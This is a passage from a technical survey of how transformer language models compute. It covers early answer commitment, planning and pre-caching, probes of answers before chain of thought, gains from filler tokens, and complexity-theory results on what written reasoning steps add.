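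Later models often avoid the problem by writing their reasons first. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (Liang, Rippe and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a growing tendency in large models that answer questions about images. The problem can return when a prompt requires the answer first. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) found that left-to-right models lost considerable accuracy under this requirement. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), an instruction to put the conclusion first removed the benefit of a prompt designed to structure the model's reasoning.

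Instruction tuning seems to strengthen early commitment. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) studied short answers from 18 models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. Its measure of how decisively a model chooses its first token rose with size from 0.31 to 0.57 in instruction-tuned models, but stayed at about 0.30 in models without such tuning. In 16 to 47 percent of the tuned models' wrong answers, the forward pass gave the correct answer a noticeable probability at the first token but ranked another answer higher. This share grew with model size.

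Opposing influences compete in a similar way when a question has no answer. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) traced which parts of instruction-tuned models promote answering and which promote declining. The parts that promote answering act earlier, and the later parts that promote declining often fail to reverse their accumulated effect.

Models vary in how well they recover once an error is in the text. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) tracked the token-by-token confidence of Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Tokens in unsupported claims fell into an overconfident phase about 1.7 times as often as those in supported claims, and the models tended to remain confident between one unsupported claim and the next. *MM-Snowball* (2026) tested conversations about an image in which earlier turns contained false statements about it. Stronger models often detected the conflict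 with the image and recovered, while weaker ones drifted further from the image. The test supplied those false statements, however, and models may recover less easily from their own mistakes.

### Do models prepare for later tokens?

A model can also use a pass to prepare for tokens it will write much later. The best-known example is rhyme. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues mapped how a model's internal features influence each other and its output. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) recounts that such maps show a model selecting a rhyme word before writing the line that ends with that word. The model settles that one word in advance but still has to find the words that lead up to it.

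A hidden state can contain information that is useful for later tokens even if the model didn't compute it for that purpose. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for why such information is there. Under the pre-caching explanation, the model computes something it doesn't need for the next token because it will be useful at a later position. Under the breadcrumbs explanation, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and the same information happens to be useful later.

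When a prediction at position 50 is wrong, ordinary training adjusts the computation there and at the earlier positions that fed into it. Training can therefore teach the model to compute something at position 10 because it will help 40 tokens later, which is called pre-caching. Wu and colleagues blocked these corrections to earlier positions and called the result myopic training. A myopic model can still read earlier states, but it hasn't been trained to make them useful for later positions. If it predicts text much worse than an ordinary model, the ordinary model must rely on pre-caching.

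They first confirmed that transformers can learn to pre-cache. At each position $n$ of an invented task, a two-layer network received a number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, and had to output

$$y_n=z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10x_{n-i})+(1-z_n)x_n$$

When the switch is off, the network only has to repeat $x_n$. When it is on, the network needs the sines of the ten previous numbers. Computing all ten only when they are needed is hard for such a small network, so it helps to compute each sine when its number arrives, even though the output at that position never uses it. The ordinary network did this, with an error between 0.003 and 0.10 depending on how often the switch was on. The myopic network's error was between 0.97 and 1.26, and always answering zero would give 1.26. The ordinary network computed the sines in advance even when the switch was on only 1 percent of the time and about 90 percent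 of them were never needed.

The result was different for ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on 64-token passages and compared their prediction loss, where lower is better.

| Training of GPT-2 | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopic model kept about 94 percent of the benefit of reading earlier positions, so most of what GPT-2 uses from those positions seems to be information it computed there to predict the next token. A second experiment continued the training of Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and the gap between the myopic and ordinary models widened with size. Larger models probably do more pre-caching, which means computing information specifically for later positions, but the models tested were much smaller than current ones.

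Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add a third explanation. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a feature useful at one position can also appear where it has no use. They repeated the myopic test on tiny models trained on children's stories and found a much larger gap, with a loss of 3.29 for myopic training and 2.53 for ordinary training. Myopic training barely affected what the models encoded about grammar.

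A large gap doesn't necessarily mean that a model plans what it will write. Some useful computations, such as finding what followed the last occurrence of a word, need two attention steps. In the first step, each position has to record which token came before it. That record is often useless for predicting the next token, so a myopic model may never learn to make it. Making the record counts as pre-caching, but it organises text the model has already read rather than planning text to come.

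Rofin and colleagues tested the connection with planning in the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. They removed one feature at a time from a hidden state and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The ratio

$$Q=\frac{\text{total change at all later predictions}}{\text{change at the next prediction}}$$

is high for features that mainly serve later tokens. If the model stored plans in such features, they should be the best ones for predicting upcoming words. For words up to five tokens ahead, features with a high $Q$ were in fact less useful for this than the others. The ability to read future words from Gemma's hidden states therefore seems to come mostly from breadcrumbs. The features with extreme values of $Q$ often concerned program code and other formal text.

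How far ahead models prepare also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) trained models on strings generated by a formal grammar and on finding paths through a network. On the grammar strings, the computation before the first output token mostly concerned the next few tokens. On longer paths, it contained a good deal of information about tokens much further ahead, which makes sense because a wrong first move may not become apparent until the end of the path.

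### What can a probe prove about the final answer?

Even if a classifier can predict a model's final answer from the hidden state before a long chain of thought begins, this doesn't prove that the answer was already settled. With greedy selection, the prompt and the weights determine the entire reply, so a powerful enough classifier could always predict the answer by carrying out the model's remaining computation itself. Researchers therefore use simple probes. If a simple probe succeeds, the state must already contain the answer or strong clues to it, but those clues may reflect only a tentative answer that the reasoning later confirms or overturns. If the probe fails, the state may still contain the information in a form the probe can't read.

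Changing the hidden states gives stronger evidence than finding a correlation. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found a direction in the hidden states that predicted the final answer before the reasoning began, then pushed the states along it. The models changed their answers and sometimes invented facts or drew conclusions that didn't follow from their own reasoning, so the early states influenced the answer. The paper concludes that the direction probably represents concepts relevant to the question that are enough to determine the answer in context, rather than a stored answer.

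Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, followed such signals through the whole chain of thought on 12 tasks, from common-sense questions to competition maths. They used Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on these tasks. At every layer, they trained a small network to predict, from a single hidden state, the final answer, the next eight tokens and the total length of the reasoning. The probe for the answer chose among 20 tokens, such as "A", "even" or "YES".

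On tasks that need many explicit steps, the early probes did no better than chance. In the Parity task, the model must determine whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. Both models counted through the sequence in writing, and the probe's accuracy was still 51 percent when only the last digit remained. After that digit, it rose to 94 percent for Qwen3-32B and 97 percent for the smaller model. Parity is a hard test for an early probe because an almost complete count does not help predict the answer. The whole sequence was in the prompt, so the models could have looked one digit ahead, but the probe results showed no sign that they did. When the task was to decide whether a path connects two points, the probe could likewise predict the answer only after the model had written out a complete path or loop.

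For knowledge questions, by contrast, useful signals appeared within the first few tokens. Xu and colleagues used these signals to decide when Qwen3-32B could skip its reasoning. The last column of the table shows how often the probe was confident enough in the first five tokens.

| Task | Accuracy when answering at once (%) | Accuracy with chain of thought (%) | Reasoning skipped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
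| Parity | 46.8 | 80.9 | 0 |
| GPQA (expert science questions) | 42.6 | 63.8 | 1.2 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 78.8 | 91.4 | 12.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.6 | 82.3 | 16.2 |

Skipping the reasoning in these cases lowered average accuracy over all tasks by only 0.03 points, so a confident early signal was usually a good sign that the model didn't need to reason. But on almost all tasks, answers read from the early states were less accurate than those the model gave when it had to answer immediately. If the early states contained the result of reasoning done in advance, the answers read from them should have been at least as accurate. Xu and colleagues therefore describe the early signal as a rough impression of the answer.

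The other two probes showed an equally short horizon. For the next two tokens, the correct token was among the top five guesses more than half the time. Accuracy then declined, except on tasks where the reasoning follows a fixed pattern. The probes could predict the length of the reasoning mainly where it grew with the length of the prompt.

These results are compatible with the finding that classifiers could predict final answers with a score above 0.9 before any reasoning. A model can have a good early guess when one pass is nearly enough to compute the answer, but no such guess when the answer depends on a long chain of steps. Both kinds of result come from a limited range of open models.

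Restarting the reasoning from different points can test when a model commits to a solution without using a probe. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) gave three open models problems with several valid solutions, cut their reasoning at nine points from 10 to 90 percent of the way through, and sampled 16 new continuations from each cut. Commitment to the final solution built up over much of the reasoning. If the model had chosen that solution at the start, even continuations from the earliest cut should nearly always have reached it. Commitment rose most clearly when the model first wrote down a trial value, by 11 percentage points for gpt-oss-20b, 18 for OLMo and 44 for the small Qwen3-1.7B.

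## Do extra tokens without content help?

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots between the question and the answer, help some recent models even though they carry no information about the problem. Like any extra tokens, they let the model compute at more positions in parallel but add no layers, so one pass still allows at most $L$ attention steps in a row.

This holds even if the model writes the dots itself. A written token can carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom layer, but a dot carries no result if it would come next regardless of the problem.

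### What width can replace

Suppose a prompt asks which number from 1 to 100 passes a test, and the test takes five layers to compute. The hidden state at one position may have room for only a few candidates. With 100 dots after the question, the network can test a different number at each dot in the same five layers, and the answer position can pick out the number that passed in layer 6. The dots are identical, so the network has to assign the candidates by position.

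Extra tokens can even reduce the number of layers needed for a chain of dependent steps, if few values are possible at its midpoint. Suppose a one-digit counter goes through ten operations, each taking one layer. The network computes the first five at the answer position and, in parallel, the last five at ten dots, starting from a different digit at each. In layer 6, the answer position finds the dot whose starting digit matches its own result and copies the outcome, so the ten steps take six layers. If the counter could hold any number below a million, the same method would need a million dots.

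Merrill and Sabharwal show how blank tokens can let a decoder reproduce an encoder's output. In the same paper, they show that transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve exactly the problems in TC0 if the number of blank tokens grows polynomially with the prompt length $n$. Researchers already knew that blank tokens couldn't let such transformers solve problems outside TC0, but not whether they were enough to solve every problem in it.

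The proof uses a description of TC0 in logic. (Strictly, it covers the version of TC0 in which a simple rule generates the circuit for each input length.) Every problem in the class corresponds to a formula about positions in the text. The formula combines basic statements, such as "position $i$ holds the letter a", using "and", "or", "for some position", "for every position" and "for most pairs of positions". This one is true if the letter a occurs at least twice:

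$$\exists i\,\exists j\;\left(i<j\;\wedge\;a(i)\;\wedge\;a(j)\right)$$

Each blank token stores one assignment of values to the variables. This formula has two variables, so a text of ten letters needs 10 × 10 = 100 blank tokens. The state at the token for $i=3$, $j=7$ records whether both positions hold the letter a. An attention head then averages the results of the ten tokens with $i=3$, and an average above zero means that at least one $j$ satisfies the condition for $i=3$. The next layer does the same for $i$. A condition on most pairs would require an average above one half. The network uses one layer per level of nesting in the formula, and the formula doesn't change with the length of the text, so the number of layers stays fixed.

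For a prompt of $n$ tokens, a formula with $k$ variables needs $n^k$ blank tokens, so a formula with three variables needs a billion for a 1,000-token prompt. Like the encoder result, the proof doesn't show that training would produce such a network.

If TC0 ≠ NC1, no polynomial number of dots lets a network of fixed depth track the five cups over series of every length. But dots can add some power. In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025), London and Kanade studied transformers with a constant number of layers, hidden states that grow only as $\log n$, and numbers of bounded precision. They proved that these networks can compute only part of AC0 without extra tokens, but all of it with polynomially many.

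### Early gains required training

In 2023, Goyal and colleagues trained models with a special pause token that delays the answer. Willison (2023) explained that the pause tokens give the network extra opportunities to "think", since it runs once for each token. According to a summary in *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), models improved on several benchmarks if their pretraining had included pause tokens, but adding the tokens only in fine-tuning gave mixed results.

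Gains from training with pause tokens need not come from extra computation. *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics* (2026) lists other proposed explanations, including that the tokens make training focus on hard predictions. It also argues that pause tokens help a fine-tuned model keep what it learned in pretraining.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that small transformers can learn to use plain dots for computation. In one task, a network with six attention heads had to check up to 364 triples of numbers for one that adds up to zero, and it learned to spread the triples over the dots. Long (2025), in *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning*, points out that this required hand-tuned training examples and custom position information, and that the network learned to do it for only one problem.

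Pfau and colleagues found no benefit from filler tokens for the commercial models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 on common question-answering and maths tests. *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* reported the same for those two models and GPT-3.

### Newer models gain without special training

*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) tested newer models on two sets of problems. One has 907 mostly easy competition problems, about two thirds of them from a US middle-school contest. The other has computer-generated arithmetic with five to seven operations on numbers from −99 to 99. Each prompt contained ten solved examples and told the model to answer immediately with only a number. Greenblatt then added either a filler count such as "1 2 3 ... 300" after the problem or more copies of the problem.

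| Accuracy (%) | Competition, plain | Count to 300 | Five copies | Arithmetic, plain | Count to 100 | Ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2 | 51.0 | 51.2 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 59.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0 | 44.0 | 42.3 | 44.0 | 52.2 | 54.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46–47 | 53.3 | 53.7 | 53.2 | 31.8 | 68.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 43.2 | 56.8 | 60.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 33.3 |
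| GPT-5.1 | 20.9 | 20.4 | 20.3 | 15.7 | 14.2 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.6 | 32.7 | 35.8 | 16.2 | 15.0 | 15.5 |
| GPT-4 | 16.6 | 16.9 | 16.5 | 10.5 | 10.3 | 10.8 |

The rise from 45 to 51 percent for Opus 4.5 is very unlikely to be due to chance ($p=4\times10^{-7}$). Dots and dummy Latin text worked about as well as counting. More filler helped up to a point, after which accuracy often fell. The oldest model with a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus, whose accuracy rose from 19.2 to 21.9 percent with five copies of the problem. Both problem sets involve a lot of arithmetic, and Greenblatt leaves open whether filler helps with any other part of the problems.

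The sharp drop for Gemini 3 Pro may be an artefact. Users can't switch off this model's reasoning, so any response that contains reasoning counts as wrong (Greenblatt, 2026, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*).

Greenblatt found that stronger models tend to benefit more, but *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (Jang, Yang and Augenstein, 2025) found the reverse among open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The smallest gained up to 12.4 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, but this was the best result from six kinds of filler at many lengths, so it overstates the typical gain.

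Selection can also inflate results. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) measured a 30-point gain for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic after discarding the roughly 90 percent of outputs in which the model wrote out its reasoning. The remaining problems were probably easier. They could prevent written reasoning in Opus 4.5, and counting to 100 still raised its accuracy from 45.8 to 57.0 percent.

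### Extra computation or a change in the prompt?

Greenblatt's prompt told the models that the filler would give them "extra space to process the problem". A reader suggested that this wording might simply signal that a correct answer was expected, so Greenblatt tried several versions of the prompt with Opus 4.5 on the competition problems.

| Prompt | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No filler, no announcement | 45.2 |
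| Filler, announced as extra space | 51.1 |
| Filler, announced as distractor tokens | 51.1 |
| Filler without an announcement | 50.4 |
| Announcement without filler | 45.8 |

The wording made almost no difference, so the gain comes from the extra tokens. They might still help even if the model does no work on the problem at their positions.

In *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) put a long row of slashes before the question. The causal mask prevents the slashes' hidden states from containing any information about the question, yet six open models still did better on two maths tests. They attribute the gains to a change they found in the models' activations. The slashes draw a little attention away from the other tokens, which alters the input to the first feed-forward step and leaves fewer of that step's values near zero. Pushing those values away from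 zero directly, with no extra tokens, gave similar improvements. Most of the gains from slashes were small. One of the largest, 5.2 points on the AIME 2024 competition, amounts to fewer than two of its 30 problems.

Baherwani and colleagues found that filler helps Opus 4.5 more after the question than before it, which suggests that this isn't the whole explanation for newer models. Repeating the word "pause" after the question raised accuracy on four-digit multiplication from 71.8 to 80.7 percent, while the same filler before the question raised it only to 73.4 percent. On arithmetic, filler after the question raised accuracy by 6.7 points, and filler before it lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. Brauer and colleagues found no gain from filler before the question in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2.

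Qwen3-235B is an exception. When the prompt had no solved examples, adding counting as filler raised its multiplication accuracy from 57.3 to 60.9 percent. When Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler from attending to anything before it, accuracy was still 60.7 percent, so this gain can't come from the model working on the question at the filler positions.

Filler can also act as an unintended instruction. When the filler was a list of animals, Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication fell from 90.6 percent to almost zero, because the model produced long outputs instead of following the short answer format.

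### Reading the hidden states at the dots

Brauer and colleagues looked for the computation itself in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On short systems of equations, filler tokens raised accuracy from 31.1 to 61.0 percent for DeepSeek V3 and from 18.4 to 36.4 percent for Kimi K2. The gains were only 3 and 8 points on questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?"

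For these sums, the logit lens showed the first number at the early dots, the second at later dots, and the total in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 answered wrongly, both numbers were still readable but the total was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

To test whether the models use these states, Brauer and colleagues took 500 pairs of questions that add the same number to different facts. They copied the stored keys and values at the dots from the first question's run into the second's. With 100 dots, the first question's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among candidate next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13 percent of cases. In sums of two facts, copying only the 12 positions where the first number was often readable produced 93 percent of the effect of copying all the filler.

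This is the best evidence that the model does useful computation on the question at filler positions. Full swaps of the answer were rare, but the answer position can still attend to the question directly, so it doesn't need to get all its information from the dots.

It is less clear how models learn to benefit from filler tokens. Baherwani and colleagues tried to strengthen this ability in Qwen3-235B with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but neither produced a benefit that persisted in testing.

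### Can filler help with serial tasks?

Long argues that filler tokens make a model's layers larger, whereas chain of thought effectively adds layers. Filler should therefore help when a problem splits into parts that can be computed in parallel, but not when it needs more consecutive steps than the model has layers.

A reply to Long's post accepts this limit but argues that filler can still help with tasks that look heavily serial. A model that normally can't complete a difficult step within three layers might manage it by spreading the work over many filler dots. The extra width would then let the model finish a chain of steps for which it already has enough layers in principle.

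Greenblatt's results support this on questions that chain facts together, such as "Who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year (1900 + the atomic number of technetium)?" Counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46 to 60 percent on two-hop questions and from 18 to 34 percent on three-hop questions. Claude Opus 4 rose from 17 to 31 percent on two hops, but only from 5 to 7 percent on three.

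All the models were at or near chance on four-hop questions, with or without filler. But Opus 4.5 answered more than 75 percent of them correctly when the prompt supplied the facts in tables and repeated them along with the question, so the failure doesn't show that four lookups exceed the depth of a single pass. Recalling the facts from training and combining them seems to be harder than combining facts given in the prompt.

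Brauer and colleagues also compared how DeepSeek V3 solves systems of equations with and without dots. In both cases, earlier steps appeared in lower layers and later steps in higher ones, but with dots the steps were spread over more positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each intermediate value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it. The comparison is visual and covers one task, but it suggests that the dots helped the model do much the same computation more reliably, without extending it beyond the depth of one pass.

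## What do written intermediate steps add?

Written steps add depth, which filler tokens can't do, because each written result returns to the first layer. In their 2024 paper on serial problems, Li and colleagues describe this as resetting the depth of the result to zero. A network with $L$ layers that writes $T$ tokens before its answer runs $T+1$ passes in a row. The longest possible chain of attention steps therefore grows from $L$ to

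$$(T+1)\times L$$

A 60-layer model that writes 100 tokens before its answer can run 6,060 sequential steps instead of 60. It gets the full benefit only if every token contains something the next pass needs, and a token can hold only about 17 bits.

### A ball under five cups

Suppose a ball starts under the first of five cups, and the prompt lists six swaps, followed by the ball's starting position. The model writes the ball's position after each swap.

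| Pass | Newest token | Swap that the model looks up | Token it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | first and fourth | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | second and fifth | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | second and fourth | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | first and fifth | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | second and third | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | third and fifth | 5 |

Each pass finds the next swap, applies it to the place in the newest token, and writes the result. With five places and ten possible swaps, the feed-forward step only has to handle 50 cases.

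The difficult part is finding the right swap. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) gives a method that works for any system with a fixed number of states. One attention head averages over the written tokens and a start marker, counting the marker as 1 and everything else as 0. After three written places the average is 1/4, so the next swap to apply is the fourth. The network then turns each count $x$ into the vector $(1, x, -1, -x)$, rescaled to length one. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 if the counts are equal and less than 1 otherwise, so another head can pick out the swap with the matching number.

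For 1,000 swaps, writing each place compares with the two single-pass schemes as follows.

| | One swap per layer | Doubling | Writing each place |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Passes** | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| **Depth needed in each pass** | 1,000 layers | 10 rounds of merging | A few layers |
| **What a position has to store** | The ball's place | Where a ball from each of the five places ends up | The ball's place |

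If TC0 ≠ NC1, only the approach in the last column works for lists of any length with a fixed number of layers. Tracking one ball is no easier in this respect than finding the order of all five cups, because a circuit could run the ball-tracking method five times in parallel, once for each starting place.

Li and colleagues trained shallow transformers on a closely related task with rearrangements of five objects. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20 percent, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. With written steps, the networks solved the task well. Because written steps also give a network more to learn from during training, Li and colleagues trained control networks to output the running result at every earlier position but didn't feed these outputs back in. The control networks got the extra training signal without the extra depth, and they did much worse than the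 networks that wrote steps. Deeper networks can do better in one pass, as the Pythia models did.

### Erasing the steps

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, asked what a trained model can still do if someone deletes its chain of thought before it answers. They prove that its accuracy can't exceed the best that any circuit of fixed depth can achieve on the task. This holds however the developers trained the model, and also if they replace the chain with filler or a copy of the question. For combining a long series of even rearrangements of five objects, that ceiling is no better than guessing. (This can be true only if TC0 ≠ NC1, since otherwise a circuit of fixed depth could solve the task exactly.)

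He and colleagues tested small transformers, mostly with four layers, and the results matched the prediction. Networks trained to write the running result were perfectly accurate at all lengths from 8 to 128 elements, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased those written results. Networks trained to write fewer steps than there were elements didn't solve the task.

On two sets of competition maths problems, erasing the chain of reasoning lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the chain's sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its tokens lowered it as much as erasing the chain did. A chain with shuffled sentences usually still contains a readable statement of the answer, which leaves the final pass little to compute. These results show how much the models rely on their chains, but not the highest accuracy a single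 pass could reach on these problems. That limit is unknown, and a model trained to reason at length may answer poorly when its reasoning is removed.

### How many steps make a difference?

Merrill and Sabharwal, like Li and colleagues, measure the number of written steps relative to the prompt length, $n$. The table combines their results for a network with a fixed number of layers.

| Written steps | What the network can solve |
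|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | Still at most the problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to $n$ | Any system with a fixed number of states, including the cups, and anything else a simple computer can do in about $n$ steps |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems in P |

A logarithmic number of steps adds so little because a circuit can test every possible chain at once. If each step is a 0 or a 1, there are $2^T$ chains of length $T$. For each one, the circuit checks in parallel whether the model would have written every token given the ones before it, and it keeps the only chain that passes. With $c\log_2 n$ steps there are $n^c$ chains, so the circuit stays polynomial in size. With $n$ steps there are $2^n$ chains, too many for a polynomial-size circuit to check this way. Li and colleagues prove this TC0 bound for one particular number format.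 Merrill and Sabharwal's bound for logarithmic chains is looser (logarithmic space), but they also found no concrete problem for which so few steps would help.

Li and colleagues show that a transformer can evaluate any circuit with $T$ gates, however deep, if it writes $T$ intermediate steps. The model writes the output of one gate per token. At each step, attention fetches the gate's two inputs, and the feed-forward layer combines them. The construction stores the circuit diagram in the position embeddings, so it needs a different network for every prompt length.

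### Simulating a computer, and being simulated by one

Merrill and Sabharwal use a single network for all lengths, and they compare it with a Turing machine. This is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes, one cell at a time, following a fixed table of rules. Let $\mathrm{TIME}(r)$ be the problems that such a machine can solve in about $r(n)$ steps, and $\mathrm{CoT}(r)$ the problems that a transformer can solve with about $r(n)$ written steps. Up to logarithmic factors on the right,

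$$\mathrm{TIME}(r)\subseteq\mathrm{CoT}(r)\subseteq\mathrm{TIME}(r^2+n^2)$$

For the left half, the transformer writes one token per step of the Turing machine. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbols it wrote and the directions its heads moved. The transformer doesn't store the tapes, so to read the current cell on a tape, it adds up the recorded moves to find the head's position, then attends to the latest token that records a write there.

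A Turing machine can imitate a transformer that reads $n$ input tokens and writes $r$ intermediate steps. It runs $n+r$ passes, each of which compares one position with at most $n+r$ others, so it makes about $(n+r)^2$ comparisons. This limits how much work a chain of thought can save. If a problem requires $n^3$ steps on a Turing machine, a transformer needs roughly $n^{1.5}$ written steps or more.

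The left half assumes an idealised transformer in which attention puts all its weight on the highest-scoring positions, a position can't attend to itself, the network can rescale selected parts of a hidden state, and numerical precision grows with the length of the text. These assumptions matter because the scores in the construction are very close together. When the model looks for swap 100, the correct swap scores 1 and swap 101 scores only about five billionths less. Real softmax attention would give the two almost equal weight unless the network multiplied the scores by an enormous factor.

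Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) remove most of these idealisations in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*. Their network uses ordinary softmax attention, writes positions in binary and keeps almost all its internal values at −1, 0 or 1, which leaves clear gaps between the attention scores. It still needs only about one token per machine step, but its depth and width must grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. They calculate that a common 16-bit number format is precise enough for texts of up to about $10^{38}$ tokens, while the same kind of rounding can break the older constructions on short texts even with 32 bits.

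Memory is another constraint, because the model can only read the steps that fit in its context window. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) shows that a window about as long as the machine's memory is enough if old tokens drop out as new ones arrive. However, this makes the chain longer. A machine that takes $t$ steps with $s$ memory cells needs about $t\times s$ tokens, so a million steps with 1,000 cells need about a billion. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025) reduces the factor $s$ to $s^c$, where $c$ can be as small as desired if the network has enough heads and layers. At $c=0.1$, the same example needs about two million tokens, ignoring constant factors.

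### Does a longer chain always add power?

The two-way simulation leaves a wide gap between its two sides, so it doesn't settle whether $n^2$ written steps can solve anything that $n$ steps can't. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, prove that they can. For any reasonably well-behaved $r(n)$ of at least $n$ and any $\varepsilon>0$,

$$\mathrm{CoT}(r)\subsetneq\mathrm{CoT}(r^{1+\varepsilon})$$

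Even going from $n$ to $n^{1.01}$ steps makes new problems solvable. The theorem doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture.

A weaker version follows quickly from what Merrill and Sabharwal had shown. According to the time hierarchy theorem, a classic result from 1965, Turing machines can solve more problems in $r^9$ steps than in $r^3$. Combined with the simulations, this gives

$$\mathrm{CoT}(r)\subseteq\mathrm{TIME}(r^3)\subsetneq\mathrm{TIME}(r^9)\subseteq\mathrm{CoT}(r^9)$$

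Some increase between $r$ and $r^9$ must therefore add power. To show that every increase does, Le and colleagues lengthen the prompt by padding it with meaningless symbols.

Suppose, for the sake of contradiction, that $n$ steps could solve everything that $n^2$ steps can. Take a problem that a transformer solves in $n^3$ steps, which is a million steps for a prompt of 100 tokens. Adding $n^{1.5}=1{,}000$ stars makes the prompt 1,100 tokens long. A million is less than $1{,}100^2$, so the number of steps is at most quadratic in the length of the padded prompt. By assumption, another transformer can therefore solve the padded version in about 1,100 steps. A third transformer can start from the original 100 tokens, write the 1,000 stars itself and continue with those 1,100 steps. It needs about 2,100 steps in total, well under $100^2=10{,}000$.

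So if $n$ steps were enough to compute everything that $n^2$ steps can, they would also be enough for everything that $n^3$ steps can. Repeating the argument extends this to $n^5$ and then $n^9$, which contradicts the weaker version. Starting from $n^{1.01}$ instead of $n^2$, reaching the contradiction takes ten rounds instead of three.

A transformer also attends to the padding stars, and most of the proof deals with this. The new network has to ignore the stars when it simulates the original one. It also has to copy the final state of the last real token to the last star, so that the first written step is the same as it would be without padding. Extra layers check that the number of stars is right.

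Hierarchy theorems usually rest on a diagonal argument. For Turing machines, one constructs a problem that every fast machine gets wrong on at least one input, typically by running each machine on its own description and reversing the result. This requires a universal machine that can read a description of any other machine and imitate it efficiently. Le and colleagues avoided this approach because it isn't clear what it would mean for one transformer to take another's layers and weights as input and imitate it step by step. Their proof still relies on the diagonal argument indirectly, through the time hierarchy theorem.

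The theorem doesn't identify a natural task that needs the longer chain. It also doesn't settle whether a smaller increase, such as a logarithmic factor, would add computational power, or what happens with fewer than $n$ steps.

### Minimum steps for particular tasks

Other researchers have proved how many intermediate steps specific tasks need, mostly for transformers with hard attention, where each head reads only the highest-scoring position.

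| Task | Written steps needed | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Follow $t$ links through a long list | Exactly $t$ | One |
| Find the $k$-th 1 in a long row of bits | Exactly $k$ | One |
| Decide whether a row of $n$ bits has an odd number of 1s | Proportional to $n$ | Any fixed number |
| Find the median of $n$ numbers | Proportional to $n$ | Any fixed number |
| Find the middle bit of a product of two $n$-bit numbers | At least proportional to $n$ | Any fixed number |

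The first two results come from *Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2025), which counts the answer as a step. With one attention head, the minimum number of steps equals the number of "yes" answers needed in a guessing game. To follow links, a player asks "Does entry 1 point to 2?", "Does it point to 3?" and so on until the answer is yes, then moves on to the next entry. Only yes answers count, so this strategy uses one per link, and no strategy does better on long lists. Barceló and colleagues prove that extra heads don't reduce the number of steps for this task, whatever the width and precision. Their result doesn't extend to deeper networks, which can follow several links in each pass.

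The other three bounds, from *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025), do cover deeper networks. The proof fixes some input bits so that they attract the attention heads, and every hidden state then depends on only a few of the remaining bits. Suppose each written token depends on at most 20 of them. A chain of ten tokens then depends on at most 200, and fixing those as well determines the whole chain and the answer. If the row had 1,000 bits and hundreds are still free, flipping any one of the free bits changes whether the number of 1s is odd but doesn't change the model's answer, so the short chain must give a wrong answer for some input.

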